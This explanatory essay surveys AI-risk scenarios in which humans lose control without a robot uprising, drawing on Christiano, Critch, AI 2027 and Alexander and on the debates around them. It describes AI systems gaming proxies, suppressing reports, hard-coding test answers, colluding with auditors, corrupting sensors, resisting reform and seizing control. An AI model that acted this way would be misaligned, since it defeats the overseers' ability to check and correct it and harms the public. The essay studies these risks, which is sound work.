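# Stories in which humans lose control although AI does what it was built to do

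## What these stories claim, and what "successful alignment" means in them

In some stories about catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), the systems do roughly the work that people built them for. Companies and governments hand over more and more of their decisions to AI because they benefit from doing so, and eventually people find that they can no longer change where their society is going. Most stories about AI catastrophe instead involve a rebellion, in which a machine acquires its own goals, hides them while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong.

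Three of these scenarios have been especially influential. In Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), AI systems get better at raising whatever people can measure, until the measurements no longer reflect what people care about. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes automated companies that trade with one another and eventually need nothing from humans. In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a small committee commands an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

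The three stories assume different meanings of "alignment". Whether together they show that humans could lose control even if researchers solved alignment, the central problem of AI safety, depends on which meaning is used.

### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. If a user asks for a cheap and sensible flight, an aligned travel assistant looks for one, while a misaligned assistant might look for the flight that earns the highest commission.

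Christiano uses a narrower notion, intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) he calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. If an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An AI can be aligned in this sense and still misread an instruction, overlook a terrible side effect, or build a second, unaligned AI by mistake. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned. His example of misalignment, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, is an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run.

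In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch uses "intent alignment" for an AI that tries to do what a person or institution wants and "impact alignment" for one that succeeds. The apple-buyer has intent alignment but not impact alignment.

Both notions concern single-single alignment, in which one AI system is aligned with one person or organisation. A purchasing agent that faithfully gets its company the lowest price is aligned in this sense, even if a thousand such agents together bankrupt every supplier. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Critch and David Krueger, gives reasons why the one-to-one case would not last. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system. Its makers might disagree about how to use it once they saw what it could do. They would also have a commercial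 reason to sell copies, and rival groups would have strong reasons to build their own. There would soon be many systems controlled by many people and organisations, and the definition of single-single alignment does not cover how they interact.

Competition also makes the alignment tax matter, which is the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes three kinds: worse performance, the expense of the alignment work itself, and delay before release. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned rival, its performance tax is 100 per cent in extra computing. Leike thought that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch easily. He mentions that OpenAI's image generator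 DALL·E 2 had stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he adds that this is only a correlation.

The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that in human evaluations people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of the raw GPT-3 model, which was more than a hundred times larger. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes aligning AI with the law, calls such a gain an "alignment subsidy". For a tax that remains positive, *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, lists two remedies from Christiano: developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. But the InstructGPT result concerns how well a model serves its user. Customers have much less reason to pay for a model's good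 behaviour towards everybody else, so a market could produce a great deal of single-single alignment and very little protection for third parties.

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to steer their society. Citizens can live comfortably on the proceeds of automated industry and still be disempowered if they cannot get any law or company changed. An AI takeover is a narrower outcome in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, as when robotic armies stop obeying any government and take the factories for themselves. Below, "rogue AI" refers to this kind of takeover.

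Disempowerment does not require anyone to die. Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* calls an AI technology "prepotent" if humans could not stop it and it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The paper calls such a technology "misaligned" only if humanity could not survive the result. By that standard, a world of comfortable, powerless people contains no misaligned AI, though most people would still want to avoid it.

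### Three different assumptions

Christiano assumes that AI systems optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. For example, reported crime is a proxy for actual crime, and a system may reduce reports by preventing robberies or by discouraging victims from coming forward. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises a current version of this worry, that developers who train systems to score well on tests of lawfulness may unintentionally produce systems that break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

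A system that lowers reported crime does what its training rewarded, and in that sense it works as built. Christiano nevertheless presents his story as a failure. The opening of *What failure looks like* introduces its problems as the most important ones "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and he repeated the point when readers questioned him. The reason is in his 2018 definition, where he warns against equating an AI's motives with the objective that its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet humans do not spend their lives trying to maximise their number of descendants. Whether the crime-fighting system is aligned therefore depends on what it is trying to do. If it mistakenly believes that its operators want low figures, it is aligned but wrong, like the apple-buyer. If it pursues low figures whatever the operators want, it is not intent-aligned, even if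 it looks obedient.

The AI systems in the story are still partly aligned. Christiano told commenters that he was imagining developers who avoid overt failures, such as machines that kill people or tamper with the cameras that monitor them. But these developers fail to give their systems the goals they really have in mind.

In Critch's story, by contrast, each AI system largely serves the company that runs it, and the trouble comes from what the companies do to one another and to everyone outside. His 2020 essay had already argued that progress on single-single alignment is inadequate for keeping humanity safe. If so, more of that progress would not prevent the outcome in his story. But the 2021 story does not describe fully successful alignment. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" which training has tuned for productive business,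 and that people eventually recognise those objectives as misaligned with human well-being and existence. Even the companies' board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve humanity. A reader can therefore say that the AI systems were aligned with companies that were themselves misaligned with the public, or that nobody had aligned the AI systems with any actual person.

People disagree about whether either story is one of successful alignment. Christiano says his is not. The answer for Critch's story depends on whether serving a company's drive to produce is the same as serving its owners, and his text can be read either way.

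AI 2027 makes the strongest assumption. In the ending where things go well technically, the superintelligence obeys its Spec, the written document of goals and rules that developers trained it to follow, and the Oversight Committee, the group of executives and officials above it. This is success by Christiano's definition, with the committee as operator. The remaining danger is power concentration, in which a few people gain control over everyone else by commanding obedient AI. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the general argument. Even if developers had solved alignment and the whole world had agreed to deploy only intent-aligned systems, whoever controlled those systems would still control most of the world's capacity to produce. Workers kept their bargaining power in the industrial revolution because the machines amplified human labour and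 their owners still needed workers. Advanced AI might replace workers altogether and end that bargaining power.

"Alignment" can also be used more broadly. Critch mentions a usage in which it means that society as a whole develops and uses AI in ways that fit human values, and he suggests calling this "civilizational alignment" to distinguish it. In this sense, no story in which people lose control against their wishes counts as successful alignment, whatever happened inside the machines. This settles the dispute by definition but doesn't help anyone decide what to build or regulate, whereas the narrower senses leave a question to investigate.

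### What a scenario can show

A scenario describes one possible sequence of future events. It can show that the sequence is coherent, with each step following from the last through familiar human motives. This helps answer the objection that one cannot imagine how humans would lose control without a robot uprising. A scenario can also show where someone could break the chain of events. Critch finds two such places in his own story. People could give every AI system a strong preference against marginalising humans, or they could lower the competitive pressure on companies until they no longer have to automate or fail. A scenario also provides warning signs, observable events that should come before the loss of control, which people can check for as the years pass.

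What it cannot supply is a probability. Each detail that an author adds is another thing that has to come true, and a conjunction is never more probable than any one of its parts:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given that the previous ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8 to the tenth power). Yet a reader who has followed all ten steps, with names and dates, will probably find the story easier to believe than the bare claim that something like it might happen. Detail makes a future easier to picture, and people can easily mistake what they can picture for what is likely.

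The computer engineer Wei Dai worried, in the comments beneath *What failure looks like*, that a vivid account of one danger can stick in readers' minds until they think it is the main or only one. He listed several others that Christiano's story leaves out or barely touches, including AI persuasion so powerful that it leaves people effectively insane.

There may be much to fear even if each particular story is improbable. *ARCHES* argues that an unstoppable AI technology is unlikely to leave the Earth uninhabitable by any given pathway, but much more likely to do so by some pathway or other. If there were twenty independent pathways, each with a 3 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 46 per cent. Anyone who uses this arithmetic has to give reasons for thinking that there are many pathways and that they do not all depend on one doubtful premise.

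Critch addresses this problem by telling his story several times, changing which jobs disappear first and how banks respond while keeping the same ending. If the variations are plausible, his claim doesn't depend on any one set of details, though it still depends on the competitive pressure that all the versions share. Christiano told commenters that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his story describes what failure would probably look like if it happened.

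### A forerunner: "Ascended Economy?"

The idea of an economy without people predates Critch, who cites earlier work in the same spirit, including *Ascended Economy?* (2016) by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander was expanding on a remark in his review of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a future economy run by emulated human minds.

He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change is good for profits. Next, an automated venture fund buys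 the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep opening mines and building factories, perhaps even spacecraft, and show every outward sign of growth without serving any human purpose.

Alexander takes seriously the objection that this couldn't happen because companies exist to sell things to people. He imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to extract steel. The two could trade with each other forever, even if nobody else wanted either product. But somebody would have to set up such a loop, and he can't see why anyone would pay for it. The first companies had to sell to humans, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on up. By the same reasoning, humans should always remain "the stockholders of last resort", though he asks, "is this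 right?"

The exceptions he can find are mostly accidents. For example, a hundred layers of companies might separate the consumer from the mine, each serving the layer below it slightly wrong, until the errors add up to something no consumer would recognise. His real-world example of an accidental loop is two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other and drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. A reader commenting as Graeme took the objection further, arguing that even if AI made almost everyone economically obsolete, a few million extremely rich owners would remain and would still want things.

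Alignment comes up late in Alexander's story. He concedes that the ascended economy might be very good for people at first, especially if governments gave each citizen some shares. In the long run, though, he thinks it turns the political problem of regulating corporations into the scientific problem of "Friendly AI", an older name for much the same problem as alignment. Automated corporations would have only the scruples that someone had programmed into them, and they would look for loopholes in any rule that limited their profits. So in his story, too, alignment is at best incomplete.

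He doubted the scenario would happen ("I don't think the future will be like this") because he expected superintelligence to arrive too abruptly for an economy to grow up around it. He thought something like it would follow only under Hanson's assumptions of rapid growth and no sudden leap in intelligence, but without Hanson's emulated minds. Critch adopts the self-contained network of companies and argues that it would be hard to stop because competition keeps the process going no matter who carries out each step. Removing or reforming any one company would leave the rest on the same course.

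## 2019: Christiano's story of goals that can be measured

Alexander's economy drifts away from human purposes because companies keep trading with other companies. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when he published *What failure looks like* on 17 March 2019, began instead with how machines learn. He doubted that an AI catastrophe would look like the familiar story of a rebellion. In Part I of his post, companies, police forces and legislatures all come to rely on AI, and people get richer for a while but lose control without any single moment of crisis. AI would need time to spread that widely. Christiano wrote that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside one AI laboratory, and events would look more like the familiar rebellion.

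### Goals with quick feedback

Christiano gives the example of trying to get a man called Bob to vote for a candidate called Alice. A campaign can try many messages on Bob and send more of the ones that work. It can also build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Either way, the campaign soon finds out whether it succeeded.

Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is a different kind of task, because nobody can find out by trial and error whether her victory would help create the sort of society he wants. Bob's adviser has to understand why the advice would lead to a good outcome. New data still helps, but only someone who already understands the problem can interpret it.

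In machine learning, a program improves by adjusting itself to examples and scores instead of following rules written by a programmer. This suits the campaign's task much better than the adviser's. Tobias Baumann, a commenter, asked why AI should make matters worse when human organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure. Christiano replied that "machine learning" largely refers to a few techniques that either try things and do more of what works, or consider several options and take the one they predict will work. Both kinds of technique depend on a score. Baumann thought this was a limitation of current methods that a more general intelligence should overcome. Christiano agreed that AI in general need not have this bias, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He added that overcoming the limitation would in some sense require solving alignment.

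His post gives five pairs of goals. In each pair, a system can easily measure its progress on the first goal, but people care about the second.

| Easy to measure | What people want |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
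| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

Christiano himself said this worry wasn't new. Social scientists know it as Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI greatly expands the search for ways to hit the target. A police chief who wants better figures can think of a few tricks and will be ashamed of some of them, while a machine learning system can try or simulate an enormous number of strategies, including many that would never occur to the chief.

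### How a measure stops working

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A city has 1,000 crimes a year, and victims report 500 of them. The police have 10 units of budget. A unit spent on prevention stops 20 crimes, including 10 that victims would have reported. A unit spent on discouraging reports stops no crime but prevents 25 reports.

| How the police spend the budget | Actual crimes | Reported crimes |
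|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 1,000 | 500 |
| All 10 units on prevention | 800 | 400 |
| All 10 units on discouraging reports | 1,000 | 250 |

A system that minimises reported crime chooses to discourage reports. Mixing the two policies doesn't change this. If the police spend x units on prevention and the rest on discouragement, then

actual crimes = 1,000 − 20x

reported crimes = 500 − 10x − 25(10 − x) = 250 + 15x

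Every unit that the police move to prevention stops 20 crimes and makes the official figure 15 reports worse.

The measure was reasonable at first. Suppose the only known way to discourage victims removed 5 reports a unit. Prevention would then reduce both reports and crime more, so a system that minimised reports would cut crime. The measure fails only once a way to discourage victims is found that removes more than 10 reports a unit. A proxy can therefore work well for years and then stop tracking the real goal as the systems that pursue it become more capable, even though nobody has changed their instructions.

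The tricks may be crude at first. Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the report forms longer, and a traffic-light system that keeps cars driving in circles because only stationary cars count as a traffic jam. He thought people would quickly see through the longer forms, and that the system would need many rounds of discovery and correction before it found a method that nobody noticed.

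Christiano follows the same process through four institutions. Society uses profit to measure how well companies serve their customers, but eventually most profit comes from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. The police create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators pass laws that seem to deal with real problems, while increasingly convincing accounts of where the world is going make those problems harder to see. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

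The investors in Christiano's story are relevant to an objection from Alexander's readers, who said that rich human owners would always remain and always want things. The investors do remain and want things, but they have wealth on paper without control over resources, and the people and systems around them make the difference hard to notice.

### Why repairs fall behind

For a time, people spot these failures and correct them. In the example, the city could send auditors to find victims whom the police had talked out of reporting, and add those cases back to the figures. If the auditors find 60 per cent of them, a unit of discouragement removes a net 10 reports (25 × 0.4), the same as a unit of prevention. They therefore have to find more than 60 per cent before prevention lowers the figures more than discouragement does. If the system then learns to suppress 50 reports per unit, they have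 to find more than 80 per cent. The auditors have to improve whenever the system does, and because they are human, they may not keep up.

Christiano worked out this stage in much more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), published soon after Critch's post. In it, an AI financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results that don't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications to make everything there appear fine. People fix all of this without much difficulty. They train advisers with a large penalty for any fraud discovered later, replace false accounts with corrected ones, and check on the city by satellite.

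In the 2019 comments, John Maxwell had suggested something similar, asking why developers couldn't use a broad variety of measurements and find out which ones generalise best. The 2021 story assumes that society does this well. People audit the auditors, and if someone tampers with a camera, a hundred others can record it. When criminals use drones to steal and kidnap, new rules make every attack traceable to an owner, and the attacks stop.

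But the checks become too complicated for people to design, so AI systems take over that work too. These systems also learn by trial and error, so they need a measurable goal. In the 2021 story that goal is, in effect, that nobody ever reports trouble. This is a better target than quarterly profit, since it covers frauds that might come out years later, but it is still a proxy. Eventually people can't find out whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons except by asking another AI system, and that system also learned to prevent reports of trouble.

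People could still shut the factories down while experts worked out what was going on inside them. But a country that did so alone would fall behind economically and militarily, and the AI systems could produce good forecasts showing this. Christiano thought that millions of systems, each pursuing some simple goal, would later together resist large attempts at reform without needing to conspire. If a reform threatened profits, approval ratings and growth figures, every system working to raise one of those numbers would have a reason to oppose it.

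In the story, people keep discussing what kind of future they want, but these discussions, which help to steer society today, matter less each year because they have to compete with manipulation that improves by trial and error. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. He told AXRP in 2021 that people in such a world could not simply reverse course, because they would have no other system to fall back on and the existing one would be powerful enough to stop them. By then, almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that did not want the changes undone.

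### How much alignment the story assumes

The 2021 version is more precise than the original about what has gone wrong inside the machines. Researchers distinguish outer alignment, whether training rewards the right thing, from inner alignment, whether a system ends up with the goal that training rewards. A developer who rewards a police system for keeping the number of reports low has an outer alignment problem. If the developer rewarded real safety but the system came out of training with a different goal, such as controlling more computers, that would be an inner alignment problem.

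In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, inner alignment is surprisingly easy. The systems keep trying to make things look good by the standards of well-informed human judges, as their training taught them to. This is about as close as Christiano comes to a world in which AI does what its developers built it to do and people still lose control. In the end, the machines make everything perfect by their own measure by corrupting or destroying the sensors, seizing the data centres, replacing the training data with permanent good news, and stopping or killing anyone who tries to interfere.

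Partial success doesn't save anyone in this story, but full success would, because a system that pursued what people really wanted would have no reason to interfere with the sensors and could help people see where their measures had gone wrong. Christiano also warned that the 2021 version was not his best guess. He had made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that a real society would manage less well, with AI committing fraud everywhere and people shouting at one another long before any system of checks became so elaborate.

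### Warning signs

The original post contains no list of warning signs, but each stage of the story implies something that people could look for:

- AI systems raise their scores in ways that their developers did not intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely do so, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into a program.
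- Official figures improve while independent evidence about the same problem does not.
- Companies earn a growing share of their profits from manipulation, fraud and influence over regulators.
- Executives, officials and investors need AI to tell them what their own institutions are doing.
- AI systems audit other AI systems, and no human can check the results.
- Many people feel that something has gone wrong, but their movements for reform have no clear target, and countries that slow down lose ground to those that don't.

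Most of these signs would have to appear in somebody's figures or reports, which are what the systems learn to improve. In the example, a city with 250 reported crimes looks safer than one with 400, so a minister who compared the two would promote the wrong police chief. The minister could learn the truth by surveying a random sample of residents about the crimes they had suffered, as long as nobody's budget depended on the answers. Once the minister rewards police chiefs for good survey results, the survey becomes a target as well.

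Prosperity makes the signs even harder to read, because people really do get richer for a while, and Christiano notes that the appearance of prosperity is itself one of the easily measured goals that the system pursues. The early stages also resemble familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying and employees who serve themselves instead of their employers. Well-informed people could argue in good faith about whether the long-term aims of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. After reading the post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it predicted a catastrophe or just described current events.

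Warnings also lose their value in the 2021 story. At first, human watchdogs can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on their warnings. Later, people train AI systems to look for dangers, and those systems always find some. Ordinary AI auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would understand. Nobody can tell the true warnings from the false ones, so people stop listening to any of them.

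This makes the later part of the story very hard to test. One would expect a long run of good news whether AI was working well or had failed in the way Christiano describes. Evidence from the early stages is more useful, because people can still investigate a fraud or a rigged test and establish what happened. Even then, fewer such scandals could mean either that developers had solved the problem or that the systems had learned to hide it better.

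### The exchange with Carl Shulman

In Part II of the post, training also produces systems that seek influence for themselves, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well and seem harmless while it is weak. Once society depends too heavily on automation to recover if many systems failed together, a shock such as a war or cyberattack may set off a cascade of failures, or leaders may simply find that the army no longer obeys them.

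Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, thought the post as a whole misled readers about where the story ends. He cited a *Vox* article in which the journalist Dylan Matthews took Part I to describe human irrelevance, not extinction. Shulman argued that any army worth having at that stage would be robotic. Misaligned AI systems would end up controlling or building such armies and would take everything humans owned, and even a united humanity could not fight back.

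Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, but he did not think they were a short-term concern in Part I. Developers could probably train systems to take only actions that lead to videos people find acceptable, and such systems would not kill anyone. The videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, and people could not see the problem without understanding facts about the situation that were beyond human comprehension. He feared that readers who pictured killer robots would think the task was to give AI a goal that rules out killing, and would be far too optimistic about solutions he considered "obviously totally inadequate".

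He conceded, however, that Part I was misleading about timing, especially in its last sentence, about humanity spreading through the stars. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of runaway technological change, so the world of Part I might not last long. He wrote that if, by 2050, someone has built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had focused on the earlier period because it contained the last chances to prevent the disaster.

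Shulman wasn't satisfied, because Christiano had written elsewhere about AI systems that tamper with the cameras to get better videos. Christiano answered that in his median outcome intent alignment was solved, so he pictured failures as near misses, in which blatant misbehaviour came late and AI systems helped defend people against other AI. He argued that most ways of corrupting a camera would leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, and that someone who expected things to go badly would imagine more complete failures. He still agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. In a clarification that another commenter posted in the thread, he described catastrophic versions of Part I as a form of "misaligned power-seeking", which he thought was the main way the loss of control becomes permanent.

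Given these concessions, Part I describes how people might lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover before one begins. It can no longer serve as a picture of a lasting world in which people live comfortably but without power among machines that do as they were trained.

Shulman doubted that even this intermediate period would last. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo the damage, including Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo it, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore expected one extreme or the other. The only stable mixture he could imagine was a divided world where, for example, AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI and its robot army stayed under human control.

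A commenter called SoerenMind found a gap in the hopeful half of this argument. Partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to work on alignment, just as they did in every other job. People could rely on the results if they could check them. But if people could check such difficult work, supervising AI would have been fairly easy from the start, and the world of Part I would probably not have arisen.

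## 2019 to 2021: objections to the story, and a survey of researchers

Shulman doubted that the world of Part I could last long. Other readers doubted that it would arise at all, or that people would be trapped in it if it did.

### Precedent and evidence

At the end of 2019 a critic on LessWrong raised three objections, the first of them historical. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best mix of quantities under a set of limits. He used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. The critic thought people generally try new methods on everything, soon notice where the answers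 are silly, and stop using them there. Somebody in 1950 might have worried that algorithms would make people forget love, honour and justice, the critic argued, but this did not happen.

One commenter replied that early algorithms only made recommendations. Dantzig could check the menu before anyone used it, whereas a modern learning system acts on the world itself, and developers have to let it act to find out what it does. But even a recommendation is only safe if someone can judge it. Dantzig caught the mistake because he knew what a normal meal looks like, and Christiano is worried about work whose results people can't judge. Another commenter pointed out that Part I describes a world in which AI runs most of the economy, perhaps over 90 per cent, which has little historical precedent. Dantzig's example does support the early part of Christiano's story, in which people catch crude failures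 and correct them.

The critic next objected that machine learning was already widely used, so a gradual failure should have begun to show, yet nothing of the kind seemed to be happening. Defenders pointed to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks learns to make its users' politics more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke added the example of police software that predicts crime and is biased against people of colour. Departments keep using it because it is cheap and helps them meet their targets, and because nobody knows how to measure fairness well enough to train for it.

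Both examples drew objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a ruler who cared about the long term would prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias. Clarke conceded the point, but worried that each decision to keep the software makes it harder to remove later. Christiano did not think that Facebook's news feed steers the world towards polarisation in any meaningful sense. He compared it to a toaster, which "steers" the world towards more toast. The feed is designed to get clicks, polarisation is a side effect, and a better feed would not necessarily be better at polarising people. He fears systems that choose their actions for their long-term consequences, and in 2019 there was little sign of those.

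Mowshowitz, who had asked whether the post was just describing current events, saw evidence everywhere that it was. He thought society had already lost most of its ability to get anything that can't be measured quickly, and that machine learning was making this old problem much worse. But Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, observed that people have relied on more and more proxies since the industrial revolution, and pursued them harder and harder, while life has kept getting better. If Part I is a continuation of the present, then the record so far is rather good. Christiano would have to answer both men that something new is coming. At present only humans steer the future, so a company that chases clicks still has people in charge who could decide to stop.

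The critic's last objection was that machine learning has many weaknesses, and Christiano had picked one without saying why. Machine learning also needs large amounts of data, so one could just as well predict that it will transform microeconomics and neglect macroeconomics, where a country's yearly output gives a few hundred data points at most. One could also write a disaster story about its weakness at working out causes. A commenter replied that he expected ordinary progress to remove the other weaknesses. He thought the difficulty of getting a system to do what people mean instead of what they measure was the most likely to remain, although he expected that developers would probably solve that as well. His reply gives a reason to worry about measurement first, but it is a prediction about research and doesn't follow from how machine learning works.

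### Would AI strengthen human judgement as well?

Shah expected people to solve the problem of Part I by default. To him, the story seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, even though people could use AI to improve it. Bob, the voter in Christiano's example, might face a very persuasive campaign, but he could have an equally capable AI adviser.

Richard Ngo made a similar argument in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), writing that if narrow AI becomes very powerful, it should improve humanity's ability to steer its course in many ways. Christiano agreed entirely, but his own claim was about relative influence. He argued that human reasoning has until now been the only kind that steers the future, and that once there is another kind, the human share of influence will fall even if humans benefit enormously. He wasn't trying to show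 that the harms of AI outweigh its benefits.

Ngo answered that someone could have said the same about muscle a few centuries ago. Machines now do nearly all the heavy work, yet people did not lose control of the future. Christiano thought the cases differed because an engine is equally useful for any goal, just as a crane can build a hospital or a casino. Automated reasoning might be much easier to apply to long-term goals that resemble what developers can train for than to other long-term goals.

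If so, Shah's hope depends on whether people can get AI that helps them think as easily as AI that persuades them. Better judgement is hard to measure, so on Christiano's account Bob's adviser would lag behind the campaign.

### What the machines would learn to want

Ngo had read Part I as a story about narrow tools without goals of their own. Christiano corrected him, explaining that the systems in it understand the world in detail and plan accordingly. Only the people work by trial and error, keeping the systems that get good results because they do not know what a system is aiming at. Ngo then no longer fully endorsed that part of his critique, but he still doubted that such systems would end up pursuing proxies.

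He argued that developers cannot run a thousand year-long trials of crime policy, so they will train AI mostly on short tasks and hope that it copes with long ones. But reducing reported crime over ten minutes is almost unrelated to reducing it over a year, so a system could not learn the year-long proxy from the ten-minute one. It could instead learn a general habit of following instructions from thousands of varied short tasks, and that habit has no bias towards goals that are easy to measure.

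Christiano replied that the same training could just as well teach a system to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. This differs from following the instructions only when the system can fool that person, and then it earns more reward. Ngo thought that a system would be bad at fooling people for most of its training, and that by the time it could, it would have settled on doing what they say. He also distinguished the feedback used in training, which has to be cheap to collect, from the evaluations that people carry out once a system is in use. Whole academic disciplines might spend years studying what the most powerful systems do, and a system that had never been trained on those evaluations would have no particular reason to have learned to game them.

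Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be small. Developers want systems that do well in later evaluations, so they will look for training methods that produce them, and he thought it realistic to gather 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. If training already covers timescales from a second to a month, about six orders of magnitude, extending it to two years adds only about one more. Going from a good two-year evaluation to what people really want is a different kind of step, because there is no measurement of the latter to check against.

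Ngo and Christiano did not settle their disagreement, but they moved closer together. Ngo said he had become much more sympathetic to the argument, but he thought it relied on an unexplored idea of which habits come naturally to a machine. Christiano conceded that his story was probably unrealistic in a number of ways. He also discussed the chance that a system would learn some benign habit, such as helpfulness, if people really tried. Depending on whom he was arguing with, he would put it at no less than 25 or 50 per cent, or at no more than 50 or 75 per cent. If systems did learn such a habit, they would be intent-aligned and Part I would not happen.

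### What would make the loss irreversible

Another participant asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano answered that they might run out of time. He thought it quite plausible that large investment in the problem would begin only five to ten years before change became explosively fast, and that even a billion dollars a year might go mostly to irrelevant work.

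Clarke had taken up this question in September 2020 because he thought the original post left it unclear. In his restatement of the mechanism, the proxies eventually diverge from the real goals, and by then people can't take back the influence they have given to AI. He proposed five causes of this inability and illustrated them with current and historical examples.

| Cause | How it keeps the systems in place | One of Clarke's examples |
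|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Whoever gives up the systems loses ground to those who keep them | Farming communities displaced foragers, even though farming arguably made life worse |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems block new rules | Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | People are richer and the official figures look excellent | Māori tribes gained from early trade with the British |
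| Dependency | The economy needs the systems and people have lost the skills to replace them | Farmers could no longer feed their larger populations by foraging |
| Opposition | The systems deceive or obstruct anyone who tries to change them | The British turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war |

Clarke thought that incentives, lobbying and ambiguity could delay a repair for a long time, while dependency and opposition could make the loss of control permanent. Shah, who summarised the essay for his newsletter, also gave most weight to those two. To explain dependency, Clarke imagined a study showing that electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid and try to refute the study, but they would be very unlikely to switch off the power. In Part I, people would also have closed many of the medical, law and business schools that could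 train humans to replace the AI.

How much the systems resist depends on how general they are. A police system that tries to minimise complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would not run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless. A more general system could do that, and could also cut funding for alternatives or weaken the leaders of a reform movement.

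The New Zealand comparison is the closest of Clarke's precedents. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. The British offered guns and metal tools for land, and each tribe had good reason to accept, since rivals with guns devastated tribes without them in the Musket Wars. The trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. But together these reasonable decisions were ruinous for the Māori. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for what Clarke puts at about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were strong enough, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more under an 1863 act, and fought the Māori in the New Zealand Wars. By 1872 the British had a large share of control over the country's future.

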